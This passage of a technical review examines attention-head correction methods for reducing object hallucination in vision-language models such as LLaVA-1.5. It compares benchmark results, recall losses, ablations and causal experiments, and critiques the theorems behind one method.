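$$y_{\text{contrast}}=\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{score}(l^+)-\alpha\,\text{score}(l^-)\big]$$

4. Add $\beta\,y_{\text{contrast}}$ to the model's original word probabilities, and choose the best of the 20 words that were originally most likely.

For LLaVA-1.5, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.8. Suppose the next word is either "bus" or "people", and the final layer gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. The stable layer scores them 2 and 1, and the unstable layer scores them 1 and 2. The contrast scores are then 2.4 and 0.6, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14. Adding 0.8 times these to the final layer's probabilities gives 1.09 for "bus" and 0.71 for "people", so the model writes "bus".

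The addition can never exceed 0.8, so *SAKED* can't change the outcome if the model originally gives the wrong word a probability more than 0.8 higher than the right word's. *SAKED* should also have a milder effect than methods that edit attention, because it changes only the final choice of word and not the information that the heads collect.

### Steering only when risk looks high

DARES, the method that Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) present in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, intervenes only at some tokens. It first stores the average attention that the user's instruction gives to each image patch. As the model writes, DARES compares each new token's attention map in the shallow layers with this stored map, using one minus the cosine similarity. When the difference is large enough relative to its average so far, DARES adds a steering vector to the attention output of layers 5 to 24. It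 builds this vector from the image tokens that the heads are currently attending to.

For LLaVA-1.5, "large enough" means more than 0.7 times the running average, so the gate can open even at fairly ordinary tokens. Hu and colleagues say the shallow-layer difference helps identify hallucinations but is not their primary cause. In the middle layers, Qwen2.5-VL showed the opposite relation between this difference and hallucination to the other three models they examined. They therefore use 100 calibration examples to decide which heads should count most in each model.

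### Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B

The table shows each method's results on COCO captions, with the uncorrected model first. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head average | 53.0 → 25.0 | 15.6 → 6.7 | F1: 76.7 → 76.1 |
| AFIP | 55.4 → 16.8 | 14.4 → 4.4 | Precision: 74.0 → 91.3 |
| SADI | 53.0 → 20.4 | 15.6 → 4.9 | F1: 76.7 → 76.4 |
| SAKED | 49.2 → 39.6 | 14.1 → 11.6 | No recall or F1 |
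| DARES | 52.2 → 27.8 | 14.5 → 8.6 | Object coverage on AMBER: 50.9 → 50.3 |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking is much less certain. The uncorrected model's CHAIR-S score varies by six points between papers, so the teams evidently used different images, prompts or settings.

SADI's comparison with earlier methods also needs care. Xu and colleagues state that they implemented all the baselines with the official default configurations. But all 126 baseline figures in their main CHAIR table and their table of caption lengths match Jiang and colleagues' to the decimal, so they most likely copied them. If they then tested SADI on a different random sample of 500 images, its lead of 4.6 points over the head average would be weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

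Li, Liu and colleagues appear to have rerun the head average. They got a CHAIR-S of 24.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, close to the original 25.0%, which is good independent support for that result. Their scores on other models were worse than the originals, at 32.8% on Shikra (originally 23.8%) and 28.0% on MiniGPT-4 (originally 21.4%), although the uncorrected models also did worse in their tests.

But their own tables have some oddities. For VCD, a method that contrasts predictions from the original image and a distorted copy, their three figures on Shikra match Jiang and colleagues', except that they list 75.2 as precision and Jiang and colleagues list it as F1. And AFIP's CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B is 21.6% with a caption limit of 128 tokens, but 15.0% with a limit of 256. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, raising the limit can only extend a caption, so it can add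 hallucinations but can't remove any. The two runs must therefore have differed in something besides length, such as the images, and differences of several points between methods may mean little.

Speed is less of a concern. SADI took 1.08 times as long as the uncorrected model to generate 80 tokens, compared with 1.04 times for the head average and 2.1 times for VCD.

### What the captions leave out

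For captions, precision is the share of named objects that are in the picture, and recall is the share of objects in the picture that the caption names. Xu and colleagues take SADI's almost unchanged F1 as a sign that the descriptions stayed rich, but if precision rises and F1 stays flat, recall has fallen.

The size of the fall can be estimated by treating precision $P$ as 100% minus CHAIR-I and solving for recall $R$:

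$$R=\frac{F_1\,P}{2P-F_1}$$

For SADI, this gives a drop in recall from 70% to 64%. For every 100 objects in the pictures, the uncorrected model would name about 70 and hallucinate 13 others. With SADI, it would name 64 and hallucinate three, so it misses about two more real objects for every three hallucinations removed. That is a good trade if false statements are very harmful, as they might be in a medical setting, but a worse one if a blind user wants to know everything in the room.

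The true loss may be larger. Li, Liu and colleagues measured the precision of the head average directly and found that it rose from 74.0% to 86.8%. Combining those figures with Jiang and colleagues' F1 scores gives a drop in recall from 80% to 68%, though this estimate is rough because it mixes two sets of tests. AFIP's own recall can't be estimated this way because the paper gives its precision but not its F1.

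The results depend heavily on the strength of the correction. The table shows Jiang and colleagues' results for the head average on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with recall estimated using the formula above.

| Strength $\alpha$ | CHAIR-S | F1 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.0% | 76.7% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 41.8% | 77.9% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 41.6% | 78.1% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 76.1% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 49.3% | 33% |
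| 0.7 | 1.6% | 36.8% | 23% |

At 0.4 the model makes noticeably fewer errors with almost no loss of recall, which would be the safer choice for many uses. At 0.6 hallucination has nearly disappeared, but so has most of the description. The main reported result comes from 0.5, between the two. SADI has a similar drop-off, and Xu and colleagues recommend settings "strictly at the edge of this cliff". Anyone using another model or another kind of image would need labelled examples to find where the drop-off occurs.

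One of Jiang and colleagues' examples shows the change in style. LLaVA-1.5-7B's uncorrected description of a living room mentions two people and a car. The corrected description omits all three, but it is about half as long and says twice that the room is "decorated with a variety of furniture and artwork".

Stopping captions early achieves similar scores without changing attention. When Jiang and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens, the uncorrected model had a CHAIR-S of 23.8% and an F1 of 74.7%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and picks the most probable, had a CHAIR-S of 17.6% and an F1 of 75.1% at the same limit. By the same estimate, beam search's recall was about 63%, almost the same as full-length SADI's. A longer caption can contain useful details that CHAIR ignores, such as colours and actions, but its advantage over a short caption on the benchmark is small.

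Attention correction does more than shorten captions, though. With both the baseline and SADI limited to 64 tokens, SADI lowered CHAIR-S from 23.8% to 15.4%, a reduction of about a third, compared with more than 60% at full length. F1 fell only from 74.7% to 74.1%.

POPE offers another check, because a model can't improve its yes/no answers by writing less. Li, Liu and colleagues found that AFIP raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1%, and the head average raised it to 85.7%. These gains are small next to the changes in CHAIR. SADI raised average F1 from 79.7% to 86.7%, a larger gain, but its baseline is unusually low. The uncorrected model's F1 was 82.2% in *SAKED*'s tests and 84.9% in AFIP's.

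Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully distinguish reduced hallucination from fewer risky mentions of objects. DARES shows that hallucination scores can be misleading on their own. Its tests on AMBER's captions also measure recall directly through coverage, the share of a picture's annotated objects that the caption mentions.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
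|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 33.2% | 50.9% |
| Steering at every token | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| Steering at every token, adjusted to fit the current attention output | 4.6% | 28.2% |
| Full method, with the gate | 22.9% | 50.3% |

The full method produces far more hallucinations than the other two versions, but it is the only one that still describes the picture properly. Of the results on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is the clearest case of reducing hallucinations with almost no loss of recall, and the gate seems to be responsible.

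### What subtraction and the choice of layers reveal

Xu and colleagues also tried lowering the logits of background patches directly, as well as boosting the patches that most heads favoured. CHAIR-S was higher than with ordinary SADI, at 31.6% with a mild penalty and 41.4% with the strongest. They suggest that the background provides useful context, and that without it the model falls back on language habits.

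A simpler possibility is that subtraction just weakens the correction, since lowering some image logits offsets part of the general boost to the image. F1 rose from 76.4% to 78.4% as the penalty grew, which fits this explanation. With the strongest penalty, SADI had a CHAIR-S of 41.4%, a CHAIR-I of 10.9% and an F1 of 78.4%, close to the head average's 41.6%, 11.5% and 78.1% at $\alpha=0.4$. Two quite different formulas would give such similar results if the total boost to the image mattered more than how the method distributes it.

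Jiang and colleagues tested the value of combining heads more directly by comparing their method with part of an earlier one, PAI, which boosts each head's image logits according to that head's own values. Applied to the same layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the PAI component lowered CHAIR-S to 26.6%, compared with 25.0% for averaging across heads. Boosting the image therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement on this model, which most of this research relies on. Averaging made a much bigger difference on Shikra, where CHAIR-S was 45.8% without it and 23.8% with it, and on MiniGPT-4, where the figures were 30.2% and 21.4%.

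AFIP's ablation suggests that the head correction is the method's most important component. Removing this correction, which combines the mean and the variance penalty, raised CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 16.8% to 49.6%. Removing the gate raised it to 22.6%, and removing the recalled attention raised it to 19.3%. But the head correction usually adds to every image logit, so removing it takes away a general boost as well as any alignment of the heads, and the ablation doesn't separate the two effects.

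The three methods that edit logits give conflicting results on which layers matter. The table shows CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B when each method acts on only part of the network.

| Layers corrected | Head average | SADI | AFIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| Early (0–4; AFIP 0–5) | 31.0% | 24.6% | 53.2% |
| Middle (5–18) | 25.0% | 20.4% | 23.7% |
| Late (19 onwards; AFIP 18 onwards) | 53.4% | 51.6% | 36.7% |

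(Jiang and colleagues tested layers 19 to 26 and 27 to 31 separately and got 53.4% for both.)

All three work well in the middle layers, which fits the view that those layers gather information from the image. The early layers are harder to explain, because SADI gets most of its benefit there and AFIP gets almost none. AFIP's gate, which blocks the correction in heads that strongly favour text, may be part of the reason, but the paper doesn't report how often the gate is closed in each layer. AFIP did best when it corrected every layer from layer 5 onwards, and correcting the earlier layers too raised CHAIR-S from 16.8% to 28.9%. For the head average, though, correcting only the early layers may be the better compromise, with an F1 of 77.1% and an estimated recall of 68%.

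### When the minority is right

Any method that pulls heads towards the majority assumes that the majority is attending to the right thing. Suppose the picture shows a dog and a frisbee. Four heads have logits of 3.0 on the dog and 0.5 on the frisbee, and the fifth has 0.5 on the dog and 3.0 on the frisbee. These are the same numbers as in the drifting example, so SADI makes the same correction. The frisbee's share of the fifth head's attention to the two patches falls from 92% to 62%, even though the head's attention needed no correction.

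Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but didn't report results separately for crowded scenes or partly hidden objects. Only a few heads are likely to pick up small secondary objects, so the limitation could explain some of the lost recall. A simple check would be to compare recall for the largest object in each picture with recall for the others.

The median could also fail if most heads in a layer spread their attention evenly over the picture, because it would then be nearly flat and wouldn't point to any object. Hu and colleagues found heads in LLaVA-1.5 that attend almost uniformly. In a layer where most heads do this, SADI would mostly raise attention to the image as a whole. AFIP reduces this risk by using only the heads with the strongest responses, but a strong response may come from an attention sink.

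Xu and colleagues suggest grouping heads into clusters so that the correction can preserve a small group attending to a second object. CoFact, the correction method for text-only models, gives more weight to heads that differ from the rest. In both approaches, agreement among heads is not enough to distinguish a useful minority from a mistaken one. That would also require evidence of what is in the patch, such as the logit-lens readings that *Same Attention, Different Truths* used.

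### Newer models

Jiang et al. and Xu et al. tested only LLaVA-1.5, Shikra and MiniGPT-4, all from 2023. AFIP's tests added Qwen-VL, also from 2023, where CHAIR-S fell from 28.2% to 16.6%. The evidence on more recent models comes from *SAKED* and DARES.

| Model | Method | CHAIR-S | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | SAKED | 40.0% → 32.2% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL | DARES | 36.2% → 26.6% | 64.8% → 56.4% |
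| InternVL3 | SAKED | 31.6% → 30.4% | Not reported |
| LLaVA-NeXT | DARES | 27.0% → 25.8% | 62.3% → 61.7% |

The changes on InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT amount to six captions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Both methods helped on Qwen2.5-VL, but DARES also removed about an eighth of the objects the model had been naming correctly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DARES had kept nearly all of the correctly named objects.

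Only *SAKED*'s ablation indicates whether agreement between heads is useful in these newer models. Without the cross-head score, CHAIR-S rose from 38.0% to 44.8% on LLaVA-1.5, from 30.4% to 33.0% on InternVL3, and from 32.2% to 32.4% on Qwen2.5-VL, a difference of one caption. CHAIR-I on Qwen2.5-VL improved slightly without the score, from 7.6% to 7.0%.

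## Testing whether disagreement causes hallucination

Corrections that make attention heads agree more reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but this doesn't show that disagreement caused the errors. The same corrections also make the model attend more to the image, which might reduce errors whatever their cause. To test whether disagreement causes hallucination, an experiment has to change how much the heads disagree and compare the result with a change that has the same side effects but leaves disagreement as it was.

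### Three explanations

Disagreement between heads may cause the error. In the beach scene described earlier, later layers may have turned a mixture of a tree, a person and a tent into "cars". If so, making the heads agree should remove errors even when the image's total share of attention stays the same, and sending the heads to different objects just before a correct word should create errors.

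Alternatively, the model's uncertainty may cause both disagreement and hallucination. A blurry patch could leave the model uncertain about what it shows, so that the heads attend to different places and the next word is often wrong. Forcing the heads to agree would then change the attention maps without reducing the uncertainty, while a sharper picture would reduce both disagreement and errors.

Alternatively, the earlier text may already have determined the word. After "the kitchen has a fridge, a sink and a", the text alone makes "microwave" likely, and the heads may attend to different places because the image contains no microwave. If so, changing attention at that point should have little effect on the word, whereas rewriting the earlier text should change both the word and the attention maps.

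Each explanation could be true for some words. When *Same Attention, Different Truths* covered the most attended patches, about two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared and the rest stayed. The answer may also depend on the layer. Correcting only the late layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B barely helped the head average or SADI, as we would expect if attention there follows a choice made in earlier layers.

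Disagreement is hard to change on its own. $D$ is the entropy of the average map minus the heads' average entropy, so lowering $D$ while keeping the average map fixed raises the heads' average entropy by the same amount, which means their attention becomes more spread out on average.

A cleaner experiment would compare two kinds of misplaced attention. Suppose a picture shows a car, a bench and a tree, and the model is about to write "car". Researchers could point every head at the bench in one run, then point half the heads at the bench and half at the tree in another. Both runs would take the same amount of attention off the car. If mixed information causes hallucination, the split run should produce more objects that aren't in the picture, while the other run should mostly produce "bench", which is in the picture. Neither SADI nor AFIP includes this test.

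### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how a single head affects the answer. Researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, save a head's output from one run, and use it to replace that head's output in the other run. If the answer changes, the head affects it.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, applied a version that they call path patching to questions with a false premise. Suppose a picture shows a dog and the question refers to "the cat". A paired question about the same picture has no false premise. The researchers measured the model's preference for the wrong answer:

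$$L=\log p(\text{cat})-\log p(\text{dog})$$

They then replaced one head's output with its output from the run with the neutral question and recorded how far $L$ fell. If the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" start at 0.6 and 0.2, $L$ is 1.10. If the swap changes them to 0.5 and 0.25, $L$ falls to 0.69 and the head scores 0.41. A positive score means the head was increasing the model's tendency to hallucinate, and a negative score means it was reducing it.

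The researchers averaged these scores over 256 examples in each of five models. Both driving and resisting heads were mostly in the middle and deep layers. On average, the driving scores totaled 1.51 times the resisting scores, but resistance was concentrated in fewer heads. The five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of the resisting total, while the five strongest driving heads accounted for 14.0% of the driving total.

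The researchers checked these roles by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero while the models answered new questions. The table shows how often the answers followed a false premise about an object.

| Model | Driving heads removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.83% | 22.50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.51% | 25.93% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.39% | 22.43% |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.03% | 42.87% |
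| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.35% | 66.13% |

Removing the same number of random heads left the hallucination rate close to the baseline. The random heads came from all layers, so their positions don't match those of the driving heads. But resisting heads lie in much the same layers as the driving heads, and removing them made hallucination more common. Position alone therefore can't explain the result. Removing the same driving heads also lowered the rate by 3 to 32 points for false premises about attributes and relations.

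This is good evidence that particular heads affect whether a model accepts a false premise, but weaker evidence about captions, where no user has supplied the wrong word. A head that drives hallucination here may simply carry information from the question, which is useful when the question is right. Jiang, Wu and colleagues also built MACI, a correction that switches off these heads only when a probe detects a conflict. Even so, LLaVA-7B's accuracy on the neutral questions fell from 63.4% to 56.9%, and InternVL3's from 73.5% to 68.8%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have made mistakes or that the heads may have other functions in these models.

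The study also doesn't test whether differences in where heads attend cause hallucination. Patching replaces a head's whole output, so the effect could come from the head's attention weights or from the values they combine. Heads that push towards different answers might attend to the same image patch. Researchers could separate the two by inserting only the attention weights from the neutral run and leaving the values unchanged.

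The result is a reason to be careful about enforcing agreement. When resistance depends on a few heads, a correction that pulls every head towards the majority could weaken the ones that keep the answer based on the picture. That risk depends on whether those heads also have unusual attention maps, which the study doesn't report.

### Suppressing heads

Researchers have also selected heads by how much they attend to the image rather than by their effect on the answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression* (Sarkar, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPIN, which ranks the heads in each layer by image attention for every token. It leaves the top-ranked heads unchanged and multiplies the outputs of the others by a small factor.

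In LLaVA-1.5-7B, SPIN suppressed about 5% of the heads, or one or two in each layer. With a suppression factor of 0.08, CHAIR-S fell from 44.4% to 26.4% and F1 barely changed, from 77.8% to 77.6%. With a factor of 0.01, CHAIR-S fell to 16.6% and F1 to 74.6%. The formula used earlier for the attention corrections gives an estimated recall of about 70% without SPIN, 67% with a factor of 0.08 and 62% with a factor of 0.01. Shikra required suppressing 40% to 45% of its heads.

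(As printed, SPIN's formula ranks heads by the sum of their logits on the image, not by their attention weights, so a constant added to a head's logits could distort the ranking, as it can distort SADI's measure. The code may use the weights.)

In *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) sorted LLaVA-1.5's heads by whether they attend most to the image, the system prompt or other text. They then set the outputs of the top four heads of each type to zero, and included a random control. The captions were at most 64 tokens long.

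| Heads removed | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6.8% | 59.1% |
| Image | 46% | 22.1% | 56.4% |
| System prompt | 20% | 6.7% | 58.0% |
| Text | 19% | 7.2% | 58.4% |
| Text, early layers only | 15% | 5.7% | 57.4% |
| Random | 20% | 7.4% | 56.0% |

Removing random heads reduced recall as much as removing the image heads, but only the latter made hallucination much more common. The benefit of removing early text heads is less certain. Every CHAIR-S figure is a whole percentage, which suggests either rounding or a sample of about 100 captions. With 100 captions, chance could easily explain a fall from 20% to 15%, but not a rise to 46%.

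Yang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when developing D-LEAF. LLaVA's hallucination rate roughly doubled when they suppressed the heads with the most image attention. The rate fell when they suppressed the heads with the least image attention, but the captions also became shorter and F1 fell.

These experiments show that a model needs the heads that bring in information from the image. All three explanations allow for that, since a model without this information can only predict from the text. SPIN might also lower disagreement if the heads it suppresses are the ones with unusual attention maps, but a head can give the image little attention and still have a map similar to the others. Calculating $D$ over the remaining heads would show whether SPIN lowers disagreement.

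### Thirty-two heads in LLaVA

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ran a more selective experiment in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. They ranked all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how much each head's attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words in captions of 200 COCO images. They then removed candidate heads one at a time and measured how the log probability of the hallucinated words changed. They also tested heads outside the shortlist, so that selection didn't depend on attention alone. The 32 heads with the largest effects came from 19 layers.

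One weakness of such a screen is that removing a head might change the probability of every word, hallucinated or not. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) addresses this by comparing a head's effect on hallucinated words with its effect on other words. A head that affects both equally would then get a low score.

Sandhu and colleagues trained a small set of changes to their 32 heads' query, key and value matrices, teaching the model to prefer human captions to its own hallucinated ones. They also added a guard that makes object words less likely when, on average, less than 8% of the 32 heads' attention goes to the image. Even if none of it does, the guard lowers an object word's logit by only 0.8, which cuts the word's odds by about half.

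On 400 new images, the combination lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 23.0%. Average caption length fell from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and recall fell from 78% to 70%. The human captions used in training are short, so the training itself encourages shorter captions.

Both versions had the same token limit, but the corrected captions were still much shorter. A better comparison uses results from the same table where the captions are roughly similar in length. With a 64-token limit, the original model wrote 49.5 words on average and had a CHAIR-S of 28.0%. With a 128-token limit, the corrected model averaged 43.7 words and had a CHAIR-S of 21.5%. The improvement in this comparison is 6.5 points, less than half the headline figure of 14.

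In the study's most useful control, Sandhu and colleagues trained 32 random heads, using the same examples and the same number of heads in each layer as for the selected heads. On 200 images, CHAIR-S was 40.0% with the random heads, no better than the baseline, and 10.0% with the selected ones, so the choice of heads clearly mattered. But the paper doesn't give caption lengths for this comparison, and the selected heads might be especially effective at making the model stop early. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't by itself establish better grounding.

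The size of the effect is also uncertain. The adapter on the selected heads had a CHAIR-S of 26.5% in the main test. The gap between that and 10.0% is too large to come from the choice of images, so something else about the two tests must have differed.

In the same study, Sandhu and colleagues retested SPIN and got much weaker results than those first reported. CHAIR-S rose from 28.0% to 30.3% at 64 tokens, hardly changed at 80, and fell from 51.3% to 47.5% at 128. They describe these results as specific to their set-up, but the results are a reason not to rely on the original SPIN figures alone.

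None of these experiments measured how much the heads disagreed. They selected heads for their image attention or their effect on words, so they are evidence that particular heads matter, but not that differences between heads cause hallucination.

### Controls for attention corrections

SADI and AFIP use differences between heads. A fair control would give the image the same total boost without the information about disagreement. Researchers could boost every patch equally, move SADI's boosts to other patches at random, or draw a new random map.

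The controls need to match the image's share of attention after the correction. Matching the sum of the added logits wouldn't be enough, because under the softmax, boosting an already favoured patch raises the image's share more than giving the same boost to a less favoured one. The table uses the drifting head from the previous section, which had logits of 0.5 on an object, 3.0 on the background and 3.0 on a text token. All three corrections leave the text with the same share of attention.

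| Correction | Object | Background | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| SADI | 27% | 44% | 29% |
| Equal boost to both patches | 5% | 65% | 29% |
| SADI's boosts swapped and rescaled | 3% | 68% | 29% |

If boosting attention equally across the image reduced hallucination as much as SADI at the same recall, SADI's benefit would come from attending more to the image in general. If SADI did better, the location of the boost would matter, but the benefit might still come from the median map, which indicates where most heads attend, rather than the disagreement map. Shuffling only the disagreement map and keeping the median map intact would test whether disagreement contributes to the benefit.

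Shuffling a map breaks up the clusters of neighbouring patches that real maps tend to have, which might harm the model for an unrelated reason. Using the map from a different picture would keep the clusters but put them in the wrong places.

The nearest test in the SADI paper compares SADI with the head average, but Xu and colleagues ran both methods at their usual settings without matching the total boost. They acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate what the mechanism contributes. They also didn't check the corrected maps against object outlines. COCO supplies those outlines, so researchers could measure directly whether SADI moves attention onto real objects and whether captions improve most when it does.

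AFIP's results barely changed with $\alpha$, the weight on its penalty for disagreement. This is a problem for Li, Liu and colleagues' explanation, because the penalty is the only part of AFIP based on the idea that disagreement is harmful. A stricter test would reverse the penalty's sign, so that AFIP favoured patches where the heads disagree. If CHAIR-S still fell by about as much, the improvement would be unlikely to come from penalising disagreement.

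### AFIP's theorems

Li, Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that disagreement harms a model. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Lower complexity gives a stronger guarantee that performance on training data carries over to new data. The theorem gives an upper limit on complexity that is proportional to

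$$\sqrt{H\bar a^2+\sum_{h=1}^{H}(a_h-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads and $a_h$ is a limit on the size of head $h$'s matrices. More exactly, it is the limit on the norm of the value matrix times the limit on the norm of the combined query and key matrix. The mean over heads is $\bar a$. The second term looks like a penalty for differences between heads, but expanding the square gives

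$$H\bar a^2+\sum_h(a_h-\bar a)^2=H\bar a^2+\sum_h a_h^2-H\bar a^2=\sum_h a_h^2$$

The limit therefore depends only on the sum of the squared head norms, and a smaller sum gives a better guarantee. Two heads with norms of 1 and 3 have a sum of 10, so their guarantee is better than that of two heads with norms of 3 and 3, which have a sum of 18. Equal norms are sure to give the smallest sum only when the mean norm is fixed. With a mean of 2, for example, norms of 2 and 2 give 8, while norms of 1 and 3 give 10.

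These norms also don't measure whether heads attend to the same place, since two heads whose matrices have equal norms can have completely different attention maps. The norms depend only on the trained weights, so they are the same for "bus" and "people", and the theorem can't explain why the model gets one right and the other wrong. AFIP doesn't change the weights, so the theorem gives the same guarantee with and without the correction.

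The proof also wrongly assumes that the sum of a head's attention weights is at most twice the largest absolute logit. That sum is always exactly one, so the assumed limit fails when every logit is zero. Using the correct value in this step would remove the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, from the result.

Theorem 5.2 has a more relevant ingredient, the mutual information $I(z_h;Y)$ between a head's output $z_h$ and the target word $Y$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem's limit on the gap between training error and error on new data becomes smaller as

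$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}I(z_h;Y)$$

becomes larger. This rewards heads that are each informative about the target word. It doesn't reward agreement as such. Heads that all attend to the same patch of sky may carry no information about "bus", while heads that attend to its wheels, windows and door may each carry plenty.

The proof first uses the information that all the heads carry jointly, then replaces it with the sum over individual heads, which makes the guarantee look better than it is. Suppose the target is equally likely to be "bus" or "car", which is one bit of information. If two heads carry the same signal and each identifies the word, the sum is two bits, even though the heads together provide only one.

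The replacement is safe if the heads' outputs are statistically independent, because the joint information is then at least as large as the sum. Li, Liu and colleagues describe heads as independent sources of information, but they use the theorem to argue that heads should focus on the same thing, which would tend to make their outputs less independent. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that agreement reduces hallucination.

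### Attention weights and contributions

Another difficulty for both the measurements and the corrections is that attention weights leave out the value vectors, which also determine how much each token contributes to a head's output. The layer then multiplies the heads' outputs by another learned matrix, which can enlarge or shrink each contribution again.

Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not faithfully explain a model's behaviour, citing an exchange from 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could often lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this doesn't make attention uninformative, and that a fair test should use alternative weights that a model could learn, not weights invented separately for each example. The exchange mainly concerned small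 recurrent networks, but attention weights in transformers also don't reliably show what influences the output.

The gap can make heads appear to disagree when they pass on much the same information. Suppose two heads each put 0.1 of their image attention on the same patch of a bus and 0.9 on a sink, but on different sinks. Their disagreement $D$ is 0.62, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two heads. Suppose also that the bus patch's value vector has length 5 and each sink's has length 0.1. Multiplying weight by length gives 0.50 for the bus and 0.09 for each sink, so the bus supplies about 85% of each head's total. $D$ calculated from these shares is only 0.11.

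Using lengths still ignores direction, so the measure can miss cases where two heads collect different information from the same patch. It would still be better than using attention weights alone, especially if researchers calculated the lengths after applying the layer's output matrix. Comparing this version of $D$ for hallucinated and grounded words would show whether the heads disagree about anything that reaches the rest of the network.
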